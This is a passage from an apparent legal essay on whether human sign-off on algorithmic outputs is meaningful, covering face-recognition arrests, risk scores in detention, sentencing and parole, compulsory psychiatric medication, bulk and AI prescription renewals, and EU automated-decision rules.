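In Ligue des droits humains v Conseil des ministres (2022), a Belgian case, the court explained what this review must involve. Staff must check whether the hit really concerns someone who may be involved in the relevant crimes, and whether the automated process has discriminated. They need clear rules and objective criteria, so that similar hits get similar treatment. They must also record the review so that others can check it. If the reviewer's result differs from the program's, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's. The court also ruled out machine-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention, partly because it might be impossible to explain why such a program had produced a hit.

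The court had figures showing why individual review was necessary. In 2018 and 2019, such review cleared at least five of every six people the automated process had flagged, so police who arrested everyone it flagged would have been wrong most of the time.

These rulings are a useful standard for judging a human review, even though they do not govern a search of arrest photographs. The EU's AI Act has its own two-person check for some biometric matches. In Detroit, three people approved Woodruff's match, but the evidence did not show how the investigator chose her from 73 candidates. Without criteria or a record of his reasons, the two reviewers may only have confirmed that she looked like the woman in the picture.

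### Mobile Fortify

US immigration officers can now get a match on the street and make an arrest minutes later. They use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a photograph of someone's face with government databases and returns possible identities with immigration information. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025. It later published an internal document according to which people cannot refuse a scan and the government keeps the photographs, even those of citizens, for 15 years.

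Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' homeland security committee, said that immigration officials had described a match to him as a "definitive" determination of someone's status. He added that officers could ignore a birth certificate if the app indicated that its holder was not a citizen. Officers who do this are treating the output as binding in a way that English courts would call fettering. In America, the arrested person could cite Kuehl v Burtis, an earlier appeal decision that Levy's judgment discusses. The court in that case denied immunity to an officer who made an arrest without a warrant after ignoring plainly exculpatory evidence. A birth certificate could be such evidence, though an officer may have reason to doubt that it is genuine or belongs to the person holding it.

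To arrest someone without a warrant under federal immigration law, an officer must have reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before the officer can get a warrant. A face match may help establish the person's status, but it is almost no evidence that they are likely to escape. In February 2026, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered immigration officers in Oregon to stop making such arrests without assessing the likelihood of escape in each case. The order was based on the escape requirement and did not settle how much a match can prove, although an officer had testified in the lawsuit that two scans of the same woman produced two different names. Illinois and Chicago challenged the face-scanning app more directly in a suit filed in January 2026.

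### Between the match and the arrest

These steps combine English and American cases, so some go further than the law of one country requires.

1. Ask for the full search result. Find out how many candidates there were, how good the image was, and why the analyst chose this one. Nobody could show this for the 73 candidates in Woodruff. An officer who receives only a name should treat it as a tip.

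2. Find evidence that does not depend on the person's face. Osorio cleared himself by showing where he had been when someone presented the cheque. Phone records, work rotas or a conversation with the suspect may answer the same question before an arrest.

3. Do not count a line-up as independent proof. The victim in Woodruff may have picked her out for the same resemblance that led the software to her.

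4. Compare the suspect's present appearance with the footage. An officer who had seen Woodruff before applying for the warrant would have noticed the pregnancy. A recent photograph might at least have shown the tattoo.

5. Follow up and disclose anything that points the other way. Dillon's claim is partly that police searched for his car, found nothing and did not tell the magistrate.

6. Decide whether there is time to do more. Hough gives an officer who suspects that someone in a car has a gun good reason to act on a database entry. It gives much less support to one who is investigating last month's cheque fraud.

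7. Tell the magistrate that software produced the name, how many other candidates it returned, and what the police did to check it. The detective in Tolbert could have described his video evidence and the match accurately and let the judge decide whether they were enough.

8. Give the arresting officer the grounds as well as the name. Under O'Hara, a constable who arrests without a warrant must personally suspect the person, so the briefing should explain that the match is only a likeness and describe the other evidence. If the person at the door is plainly not the one in the footage, the constable can no longer hold that suspicion and should not make the arrest.

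## Using a risk score to detain, bail, sentence or parole

After an arrest, someone has to decide whether to keep holding the person, and later perhaps whether to imprison or release them. These decisions depend partly on what the person will do next, which a risk score forecasts. Porcha Woodruff could show that a face match was wrong because she was plainly not the woman in the video. A man in a cell has no such way to disprove a forecast about him, and if the officer detains him, nobody can find out what he would have done if released.

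### How developers make a score

Developers usually start with the records of people who have already been through the system and note who later missed court or committed another offence. They look for facts that were more common among those who did, such as earlier arrests, and give each fact a number of points. They then work out how often people with each total went on to offend, and someone chooses the totals at which "medium" and "high" risk begin. *Updating the NYC CJA Release Assessment*, a research report on a tool for New York City's courts, follows similar steps, from point values to estimated rates of court attendance to thresholds for recommending release. Machine-learning tools such as Durham's HART find more complicated patterns, but they also learn from past cases and need cut-offs.

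Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people, 200 of whom will offend within two years. It puts 150 people in the high band, and 60 of them (40%) offend. Of the other 850, 140 (about 16%) offend. The score is informative, since people in the high band are roughly two and a half times as likely to offend as everyone else. But an officer who detained the whole high band, believing each person in it would offend, would be wrong about 90 of the 150 and would miss 140 of the 200 people who offend.

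The tool cannot identify which 60 of the 150 will offend. Experts interviewed by the news organisation ProPublica made the same point about parole scores, which may predict that 40 out of 100 people will reoffend, but not which 40.

The figure shrinks further when the decision covers a shorter period than the forecast. Two years contain 365 two-day periods. If the 60 people's first new offences were spread evenly over them, a given person in the high band would have about a one in 900 chance of offending on a particular weekend. The risk may well be higher just after an arrest, but even if it were ten times higher, it would be about one in 90. For the man in the English police station, "high risk" could therefore be an accurate label but very weak evidence that he will offend before Monday.

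### A tool that could not recommend release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment since 2013 to help officers decide whether to hold people during deportation proceedings. It considers facts such as family ties, time in the country and criminal history, according to the ACLU's *NYCLU Lawsuit*. It could originally recommend release without payment, release on bond (a sum of money that the person forfeits by not appearing), or detention without bond, or it could refer the case to a supervisor. ICE removed the bond recommendation in about 2015 and the release recommendation in 2017. It confirmed the second change but said that officials could always override a recommendation to detain, as reported in The Daily Beast's *Is ICE's 'Risk Tool' Sentencing Innocents to COVID-19 Death?*

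Two detainees, Jose Velesaca and Abraham Uzategui Navarro, sued ICE in 2020, alleging that its New York office had a secret policy of releasing almost nobody. In *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), federal judge Hellerstein relied mainly on the office's release figures, which a researcher had calculated from ICE's own data.

| Decisions by ICE's New York office | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
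|---|---|---|
| All cases: released without bond | 16% | under 2% |
| All cases: bond set | 13% | under 0.1% |
| Low flight risk and low danger: released without bond | 348 of 874 (40%) | 9 of 322 (3%) |
| Low flight risk and low danger: bond set | 61 of 874 (7%) | 3 of 322 (1%) |
| Low flight risk and low danger: held without bond | 465 of 874 (53%) | 310 of 322 (96%) |

Under the statute, the government "may" detain or release people in this position, so both sides accepted that officers had to consider each case. The government argued that they did. It said that the tool was referring more cases to supervisors, that officers were departing from it more often, and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in 2019 were of people with convictions or pending charges. Hellerstein replied that none of this explained a sudden fall in releases, since the government did not claim that the people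 it arrested had changed markedly around 2017. The figures for low-risk people are particularly hard to explain, because ICE's own tool had rated them unlikely to flee or endanger anyone.

Hellerstein found that the detainees were likely to prove that the policy existed. He ordered the office not to apply stricter standards for release than it had used before 6 June 2017. The ruling was preliminary, and the changes to the tool were only supporting evidence. They still weakened ICE's case, because it is difficult to claim that officers consider release in every case when the agency has removed release from the list of recommendations.

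The government's point that officers departed from the tool offers limited reassurance. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a study of ICE's decisions, found that officers began rejecting the tool's recommendations in February 2017, before ICE removed release as a possible recommendation. The detainees' lawyers at the New York Civil Liberties Union alleged in their complaint (NYCLU, 2020) that once the tool could recommend only detention, the New York office treated that recommendation as practically binding. If both accounts are right, officers overrode the tool when it favoured release and followed it when it favoured detention, without much thought about the person in custody in either case.

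The government withdrew its appeal in October 2020, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. That December, the NYCLU asked the court to enforce the order, saying ICE was still using the altered tool and had responded with little more than a form, an email and two short training sessions. The two sides held settlement talks in 2021.

### When the government says there is nothing to decide

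In Velesaca, the government accepted that officers had to make an individual decision. Since 2025 it has argued that millions of people are not entitled to one, because people who entered the country without inspection, however long ago, are covered by a different provision, under which officers "shall" detain them. On that reading, they cannot ask an immigration judge for bond, and evidence that they are harmless makes no difference.

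Most appeal courts that have ruled on this argument have rejected it. Law360's *2 More Circuits Reject No-Bond Rule For Interior ICE Arrests* reports that divided panels of the Seventh and Ninth Circuits did so, joining four other circuits. The First Circuit became the seventh to reject it on 13 August 2026, according to the ACLU's *Federal Appeals Court Upholds Rights of Detained Noncitizens to Bond Hearings* (2026). The Fifth Circuit accepted the government's reading in February. The ACLU, which represents the detainees in the First Circuit case, adds that the chief immigration judge told colleagues to ignore declaratory judgments like the one in that case, and that those colleagues have continued to deny hearings.

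An officer therefore has to know which provision applies before looking at a score. If it uses "may" detain, the officer has to weigh a low score. If it uses "shall", the score is irrelevant, but the officer still has to establish that the provision covers this person.

### The extra work of saying no

British immigration officials use a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). An official inspector described it in 2021 as a triage tool for assessing how easily the Home Office could remove someone and how much harm they posed. Privacy International says in its *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) that the tool's recommendations also relate to decisions to detain people. The Guardian, citing Home Office manuals, reported in 2024 that officials must give a written explanation if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it.

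It is reasonable to ask officials to explain why they depart from a recommendation, since they can be prejudiced or careless, but if only departures need explaining, a busy official can avoid the work by agreeing. Requiring a short reason for either choice would remove that incentive and show whether officials who agree have anything to say about the person. Privacy International alleges that "design nudges" such as requiring an explanation only for departures encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. Outsiders cannot easily test the allegation, partly because the ICO, the data-protection regulator, has allowed the Home Office to withhold some details of how IPIC works.

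Privacy International's complaint covers a second tool, which produces a "harm score" for people on immigration bail. The score sets the minimum time someone must wear a GPS ankle tag before they can move to a handheld tracker. The Home Office said it was using this tool in every case during a period in 2023 when it carried out 1,768 reviews. An official who thinks someone should come off the tag sooner needs to be able to shorten that minimum, or it will be determined by the score alone.

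### Loomis and the warnings

In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The sentencing judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates people from one to ten on three kinds of risk. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment.

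Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a score whose method was a trade secret, that the score judged him by a group, and that it took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It noted that he could check the 21 answers about his record that accompanied the score. This only partly answers his first argument, because a defendant can confirm that a form correctly lists 12 arrests without learning whether the company gave them too much weight.

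In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the court allowed judges to use COMPAS to help decide whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and on what conditions. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also cannot be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can be supervised in the community, and the judge must explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that courts may "consider" the score but not "rely" on it.

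These limits are hard to apply because a judge who concludes that someone cannot be supervised safely in the community has often, in effect, decided to send them to prison. The requirement of independent support is also weaker than it looks. The court accepted Loomis's history as a separate reason for the sentence, but COMPAS scores are based largely on criminal history, so his arrests and failures on supervision were counted twice.

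The court also required any report containing a COMPAS score to warn the judge of four things:

- The company keeps secret how it weighs the factors.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

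A judge can read all this and still pass the same sentence. Loomis's report had already warned that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence was or whether someone went to prison. The judge cited the score anyway when ruling out probation, but later said the sentence would have been the same without it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence.

One case cannot show that warnings never work, and the judge may have been right about the sentence. But the four warnings give judges reasons to doubt a score without any measure of how much to doubt it. A judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" about a tool still does not know whether to discount a score of eight slightly or ignore it. A more helpful warning would include how many people out of 100 with that score went on to offend in Wisconsin, and over what period, but in 2016 nobody had done the study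 needed to produce those numbers.

### Virginia requires a person, and Louisiana removes the choice

Virginia passed a law in 2025 on the use of AI tools in criminal justice. The law, set out in the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), forbids anyone to make decisions about pre-trial detention, prosecution, sentencing, probation or parole, among others, "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". Its sponsor, Cliff Hayes, wanted to prevent "over-reliance" on the tools, according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025).

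The law does not define "involvement" or specify whether the person must look at anything besides the score, understand how the tool works or give reasons. A judge who approved every recommendation without reading it would arguably be involved, as a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. An earlier draft from the Virginia General Assembly (2025) would have more clearly prohibited this by banning decisions made "solely on the basis of" a tool's recommendation, but the final law omitted those words.

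The preceding sentence in the law may be more useful to a defendant. It requires the judicial officer or other person charged with the decision to make it, so a defendant could argue that a judge who merely passed on a score had not made the decision. The law also leaves the use of a recommendation open to "any challenge or objection permitted by law", which preserves existing objections but does not appear to create a new one.

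In Louisiana, a risk score can prevent the parole board from making a choice. Under a 2024 change to the law, the board may grant parole only if the prisoner has a "low-risk level designation" from an approved tool and meets other conditions. *Committee on parole, Board of Pardons*, the Louisiana Legislature's text with amendments up to 2025, keeps this requirement. The text does not itself cancel hearings, but a hearing can achieve little if the board has no power to release the prisoner. ProPublica found that at least 70 hearings were cancelled between August and mid-December 2024 because of risk scores.

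One of those hearings was for Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair and was serving 20 years for drug offences. The state's tool, TIGER, had rated him a moderate risk. The rating is based mostly on a prisoner's past, such as age at first arrest and earlier parole violations, and doesn't count efforts at rehabilitation. In 2021, the board had released Alonzo Allen, who had the same score and a similar record, after a prison warden praised his progress. A board member asked Allen whether the tool might be wrong. If the board now decides that a score is wrong, it can no longer act on that decision.

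Another Louisiana statute still requires the board to decide whether there is a "reasonable probability" that the prisoner is able and willing to obey the law (Louisiana Legislature's *Parole consideration and hearings*). The board never makes that judgment for prisoners rated moderate or high risk. The legislature itself removed the choice, so this is not fettering. People still exercise judgment, but earlier and about everyone at once, when they approve the tool and set the cutoff for "low" risk. Legal scholars told ProPublica that the change may violate the US Constitution's ban on increasing punishment retroactively. That argument concerns prisoners' rights and does not depend on whether a person or a program made the decision.

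State senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the law, said he wanted a more efficient system that gave priority to the most deserving prisoners. Another argument for such a rule is consistency, since prisoners with the same score no longer depend on which board members hear their case. But the tool's creators had designed it to identify what help prisoners needed. According to LSU, whose researchers helped develop the tool, advocates had also used a promising score as one argument for releasing Andrew Hundley, who had received a life sentence for a murder he committed at 15.

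The board freed 185 prisoners in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, compared with 858 in the previous two, ProPublica reported. The score requirement explains only part of this drop. The 2024 changes also required unanimous votes and longer clean disciplinary records, and the board's director said that many prisoners with easier cases had already been released under an earlier reform.

### What a signer may do with a score

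A signer who has a choice under the law may give weight to a risk score, sometimes a lot. To do that sensibly, they need to turn the score's label into a number, an outcome and a period, such as "about 40 in 100 people with this score offended within two years". They should then check which facts the score already includes. If a person's score is high because of many previous arrests, the arrests and the score are largely the same evidence, and the signer should not count them as two reasons to detain that person.

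The signer may also depart from the score. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10% of cases and said managers should encourage them to use their judgment. New York City's judges depart from their tool far more often. From 2021 to 2023, it recommended release without bail or supervision for 79% of people charged with violent felonies, but judges granted it to only 25%, according to the Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025). These figures show that judges did not feel bound by the tool, but not that their decisions were better. A departure needs a reason connected to the person or to something the tool does not measure. The ICE officers who rejected release recommendations seem instead to have had a general preference for detention.

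The custody officer might learn that the man in the cell has attended every previous court date and has a job to go to on Monday. These facts may not change his risk score, but they bear on whether he will turn up, and the officer may release him despite a high score. If he has missed his last two hearings and told the arresting officer that he is leaving town, the custody officer may well have reasonable grounds to hold him. Those grounds are the missed hearings and what he said, and they would be equally strong if his score were low.

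## Prescribing, and medicating without consent

A signature can authorize a hospital to inject a patient with a drug the patient has refused. Ordinary prescribing is not coercive, because the patient usually wants the drug and can choose not to take it. It still helps show what a signature requires, because the law lets only a few professions prescribe, and some doctors signed prescriptions in bulk long before they had AI. Courts and regulators have often had to decide whether a clinician exercised any judgment before signing, and they can get precise numbers from pharmacy records.

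### The second doctor under section 58

A hospital in England or Wales that detains a patient under the main civil powers can generally give them medication for mental disorder without consent for three months. After that, if the patient refuses or cannot consent, section 58 of the Mental Health Act requires a second opinion appointed doctor to certify that the treatment is appropriate. In England, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the health and care regulator, appoints this doctor, who cannot be the clinician in charge of the treatment and must consult a nurse and another professional involved in it. The Mental Health Act 2025 will shorten the three months to two, but that change is not yet in force.

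Mr Wilkinson, a patient at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, strongly opposed the antipsychotic drug his doctor proposed. A second doctor signed the certificate, and staff gave him the drug by force twice. CASCAIDr's *RMO Broadmoor Hospital and Mental Health Act Commission Second Opinion Doctor* (2017) records that the treatment carried an acknowledged risk of sudden death for a man of his age with his heart condition. An independent consultant disagreed with the treatment, and Wilkinson wanted all three doctors cross-examined.

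In R (Wilkinson) v Broadmoor (2001), the Court of Appeal held that a judge would have to decide whether the criteria for forcible treatment were met and could hear oral evidence if necessary, according to Legal Action Group's *R (Wilkinson) v RMO Broadmoor Hospital*. Lord Justice Simon Brown said that the second doctor, who certifies the treatment, may consider the treating doctor's views, because the treating doctor knows the patient best, but must judge independently whether the patient should have the treatment. He added that a certificate would carry real weight in a contested case only if the second doctor showed "a less deferential approach than appears to be the norm".

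Bowen, who was Wilkinson's barrister, argues in *Detained patients and the right to refuse treatment* that the ruling greatly strengthened a detained patient's right to refuse, but he concedes that it raised as many questions as it answered. One was how often psychiatrists would have to give evidence in person. In R (N) v M (2002), the same court said that this should not often be necessary, but the second doctor still had a duty to judge independently.

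An AI summary that reached both doctors would threaten the second doctor's independence, as it would when two doctors recommend detention. The second doctor can agree with the plan, but must be able to explain why this patient should have the drug, not just say that some reasonable psychiatrist might have proposed it.

### Why the second doctor owes reasons

John Wooder had been in secure hospitals since 1985, after he killed a man while mentally ill. He complained of very unpleasant side effects from his medication and wanted a period without it. In October 2000, Dr Feggetter interviewed him and certified the same day that Wooder should be given the medication without his consent. Wooder's solicitors then asked for the doctor's reasons (*Wooder, R (on the application of) v Feggetter & Anor*, Court of Appeal, 2002).

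The Mental Health Act Commission, which appointed second doctors at the time, replied on Feggetter's behalf. It first wrote that Feggetter had accepted that Wooder lacked the capacity to consent. Four days later, it corrected this, saying that Feggetter thought Wooder could give valid consent but was refusing. The difference matters because forcing a drug on someone who understands the choice overrides a competent refusal. The mistake also shows the danger of having anyone but the signer explain a decision. Software that drafts reasons from a file could easily make the same mistake.

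The court held that a second doctor who authorises treatment against a competent patient's will must give reasons. Lord Justice Brooke did not accept that a decision needed less explanation because a doctor had made it using clinical judgment. The doctor must deal clearly with what they reasonably regard as the substantive points, but need not "dot every 'i' and cross every 't'". Feggetter had written a two-page letter to the commission the day after his visit, and Brooke thought the letter and the certificate together would have served admirably as a statement of reasons.

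The doctors' side worried that judges would pick apart the wording of clinicians who were not used to writing for a court. Brooke answered that a patient needs the court's permission to bring a challenge, which requires a real prospect of showing that the doctor missed a substantive point or relied on a material error. The patient should receive the reasons as soon as practicable, unless disclosure would likely cause serious harm to someone's physical or mental health.

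### How often the second doctor changes anything

In 2022/23, second opinions left the treatment plan unchanged in 76% of cases (8,513 plans), according to CQC's *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2022/23*. The law firm Mills & Reeve, summarising the same report, adds that second doctors changed 18% of plans slightly and 4% significantly, which implies roughly 450 significant changes that year. The following year, according to Mills & Reeve, the unchanged share was 77%, out of 15,689 requests.

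We can't tell from these figures whether second doctors are still as deferential as Simon Brown thought. A treating doctor who knows that a stranger will check the plan may propose a more cautious one, so the safeguard can work even if the second doctor changes nothing. A "slight" change may also leave the patient taking a drug they object to. But the second doctors altered more than a fifth of plans, which would be unlikely if they signed whatever they received.

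The provisions on detention require the doctor to have "personally examined" the patient, but section 58 does not. CQC counts online meetings as visits, though its records don't show how many there were. The second doctor can therefore certify injections after a video call, which would not be enough to recommend detention. By then, though, the patient has been in hospital for some time, and the doctor can question staff who see them every day. Remote visits may also reduce delays. In 2022/23, second opinions started an average of 28 days after they were requested.

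In American prisons, a panel can approve medication without the prisoner's consent. In Washington v Harper (1990), the US Supreme Court upheld a Washington State policy under which a psychiatrist, a psychologist and a prison official heard the case of any prisoner who refused antipsychotic drugs. None of them could be treating or diagnosing him at the time, and the panel could approve the drugs only if its psychiatrist agreed. The Court held that the Constitution allowed this without a judge if the prisoner was dangerous to himself or others and the treatment was in his medical interest. Justice Stevens, dissenting, objected that the panel members worked alongside the doctors whose decisions they were reviewing. English law deals with that problem better by bringing in an outside doctor, though it gives the patient no hearing before a panel.

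### The American cases on bulk prescribing

US law adds a rule for controlled drugs, such as opioids and stimulants. Under a federal regulation, 21 CFR 1306.04, a prescription for one of these drugs is effective only if an individual practitioner issues it for a legitimate medical purpose and "in the usual course of his professional practice". A licensed doctor's genuine signature is therefore not enough to make the prescription valid.

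Thomas Moore, a doctor in Washington, DC, was registered to prescribe methadone to people addicted to heroin. In about five and a half months, three pharmacies filled 11,169 of his prescriptions, for roughly 800,000 tablets. On 54 days he wrote more than 100, which would leave less than five minutes per patient in an eight-hour day. He gave inadequate physical examinations or none, ignored the results of the tests he did run, let patients choose their own dose, and charged by the number of tablets. In United States v Moore (1975), the Supreme Court held that a registered doctor who acts outside the usual course of professional practice can be convicted as a drug dealer.

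Internet pharmacies later let doctors sign faster and for people much further away. Christopher Smith ran one in Minnesota that sold painkillers to customers who filled in a form about their health. Philip Mach, a doctor in New Jersey, approved about 72,000 of the orders in roughly a year, an average of nearly 200 a day, without examining the customers. Federal prosecutors charged both men, and a jury convicted Smith in 2006. Congress responded to such businesses in 2008 by requiring doctors to evaluate patients in person at least once before prescribing controlled drugs over the internet, with exceptions for telemedicine. Officials have largely suspended that requirement since the pandemic.

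Subscribers to Done Global, a telehealth company, could have its system automatically request a refill of Adderall, a stimulant, each month. According to prosecutors, the company limited first appointments to under 30 minutes, refused to pay clinicians for follow-up care, and arranged prescriptions for more than 40 million pills. In November 2025, a jury in San Francisco convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, of conspiring to distribute the drugs illegally. Automating a refill request is not itself a crime, but Done's clinicians had too little reason or opportunity to question the requests.

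However, a doctor who signs a prescription carelessly does not necessarily commit a crime. Two doctors convicted of unlawfully prescribing opioids took their cases to the Supreme Court in Ruan v United States (2022). The Court held that once a doctor produces evidence of being authorised to prescribe, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the doctor knew the particular prescriptions were unauthorised, or intended them to be. It rejected the government's proposal to judge the doctor by an objective standard of good faith, but accepted that jurors could infer knowledge from how unreasonable the doctor's conduct was.

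Ruan might therefore protect a doctor from a drug-dealing conviction if the doctor sincerely trusted a bad AI recommendation. It would not prevent a negligence claim or action against the doctor's licence, because neither generally requires proof that the doctor knew they were doing wrong.

### Professional discipline in the UK

The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, tells them in its 2021 prescribing guidance that they are responsible for the prescriptions they sign and should prescribe only if they know enough about the patient's health. It generally allows remote prescribing, but doctors must physically examine a patient before prescribing cosmetic injections such as Botox. In 2025, the pharmacy regulator tightened its guidance on online sales, so that prescribers of higher-risk medicines cannot rely on a questionnaire alone.

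A large British case of empty signatures involved abortion certificates. The Abortion Act 1967 normally requires two doctors to form an opinion in good faith that the woman meets the legal grounds. In 2012, CQC inspected 249 clinics and hospitals and found evidence at 14 of them that doctors had signed forms in advance, much as Victorian doctors had signed blank certificates of insanity. The GMC looked into 67 doctors but struck none off. A doctor who signs before knowing who the patient is cannot have formed an opinion about her, even though she may well have met the legal grounds and a second doctor may have considered her case properly.

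### Utah lets an AI system renew prescriptions

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI system made by Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. Perrone (2026) explains in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the system checks a national pharmacy database for the original prescription and asks the patient about their medical history. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

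American law normally reserves prescription renewals for licensed professionals. To let Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions, Utah agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against the company as long as it keeps to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The contract reduces the doctor's role in stages. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the stages, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the numbers.

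| Phase | When a doctor sees the renewal | Requests in each group of medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One | Before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 |
| Two | Soon after the AI issues it | Next 1,000 |
| Three | If the AI refers it to a doctor, or it falls in a random sample | All later requests |

The doctor's review in the second phase can reveal a pattern of errors, but it may come too late for the patient whose prescription was wrong. For most renewals in the third phase, the doctor's signature is no longer what Baum and Laux call a gate.

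The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the programme, arguing that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient. State officials refused the next day because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer, but it will no longer apply to any group of medicines that reaches the second phase.

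Results from the first five months give some idea of how much the doctors' review added. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

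So out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend renewing 720, and a doctor would hold up about 65 of those. Under phase three, most of the 65 would go straight to the pharmacy. Some of those patients would have come to no harm, since a doctor may ask for a blood test without having found a dangerous error. But the reviewing doctors worked from information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed anything it failed to ask about.

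Later figures are harder to interpret. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests between January and September. The company reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state. In 13 of the renewals reviewed, there were safety concerns and both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI.

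The main dispute is over what patient data the system can access. Alan Smith, who chairs the licensing board, told Perrone that patients' health has often changed when he sees them after six months. The list of drugs includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient develops internal bleeding. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine who found no evidence in the public documents that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes. They object that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

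Utah officials reasonably reply that human doctors often renew prescriptions with little information too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the advantages of giving the AI a patient's full records with the conditions in which doctors across the country routinely make these decisions. If many doctors renew prescriptions after only a glance, an AI that asks every patient about side effects could be safer. To find out, Utah will need to compare the AI with ordinary renewals, because agreement between the AI and Doctronic's doctors does not show how patients would have fared elsewhere.

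Accountability is a separate problem. Openly automating a renewal is more honest than having a doctor approve it unread, but still no clinician has decided that the patient should have the drug. The state's contract preserves injured patients' right to seek legal remedies from Doctronic. According to the JAMA Internal Medicine article, however, the company's terms of service cap damages and require patients to arbitrate individually.

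KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that Utah went further in October 2026, authorising an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, though a doctor must still review every case. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill Congress has not passed, would let AI qualify as a prescriber under federal drug law if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, cleared or authorised the technology. An FDA spokesperson told Perrone in July that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. UK law lists the professions whose members may prescribe, and software is not on the list.

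This offers little support for letting AI authorise compulsory medication. Utah's patients ask for a drug they already take, and they can stop taking it or request a human doctor. Under section 58, by contrast, a second doctor is involved because the patient has refused or cannot choose.

### Signs of an empty signature

The number of signatures is the easiest indicator to measure, but it means little unless we know how much work each one should involve. A family doctor may properly sign a large batch of routine repeat prescriptions after a pharmacist has checked them. Moore's hundred a day were damning because he was supposed to examine people with an addiction and adjust their doses.

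Speed is stronger evidence, because below a certain time nobody could have read anything. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process was meant to speed up payment for routine tests and did not deny anyone care. Several states now require a clinician's own judgment before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. California's law, in force since 2025, lets only a qualified clinician make that decision. Arizona's, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment.

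Lack of contact with the patient matters most when the patient could have told the signer something that was not in the records. Mach's customers had a reason to write whatever would get them painkillers, and he had no way of telling who was lying. A doctor renewing a thyroid drug may learn more from a recent blood test than from a conversation, so a missing test would be the more serious gap for that decision.

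Prosecutors and regulators also look for a signer who never refuses. Cigna's doctors, by contrast, rejected claims in batches after software flagged them. In both cases, the suspicious pattern is that the signer almost never departs from what the system recommends or the customer requests. A signer may properly follow good advice every time, so a court would also want to see some cases in which a careful clinician should have disagreed.

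## When a human's involvement takes a decision outside the rules on automated decisions

The main European and British data-protection rules on automated decisions apply only when no person took a meaningful part. An organisation that adds a human step can therefore avoid duties it would owe if the software decided alone. Whether it succeeds depends on what that person did. Courts and regulators have examined this mostly in disputes about taxi drivers, loans and job applications, but the same wording governs the police.

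### Article 22 and its police counterpart

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" with legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour.

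An organisation may still let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Tighter limits apply to health data and other sensitive information. Separate articles entitle the person to meaningful information about the logic of the decision.

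When police process personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, the EU's Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR. Each member state has to write the directive into national law. Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Police cannot rely on consent or a contract, which is sensible because someone in custody has little freedom to refuse.

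Both articles cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European regulators warned in 2017 that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that a token gesture does not count. If the involvement is real, neither article applies, however much the software contributed.

### What the human step saves

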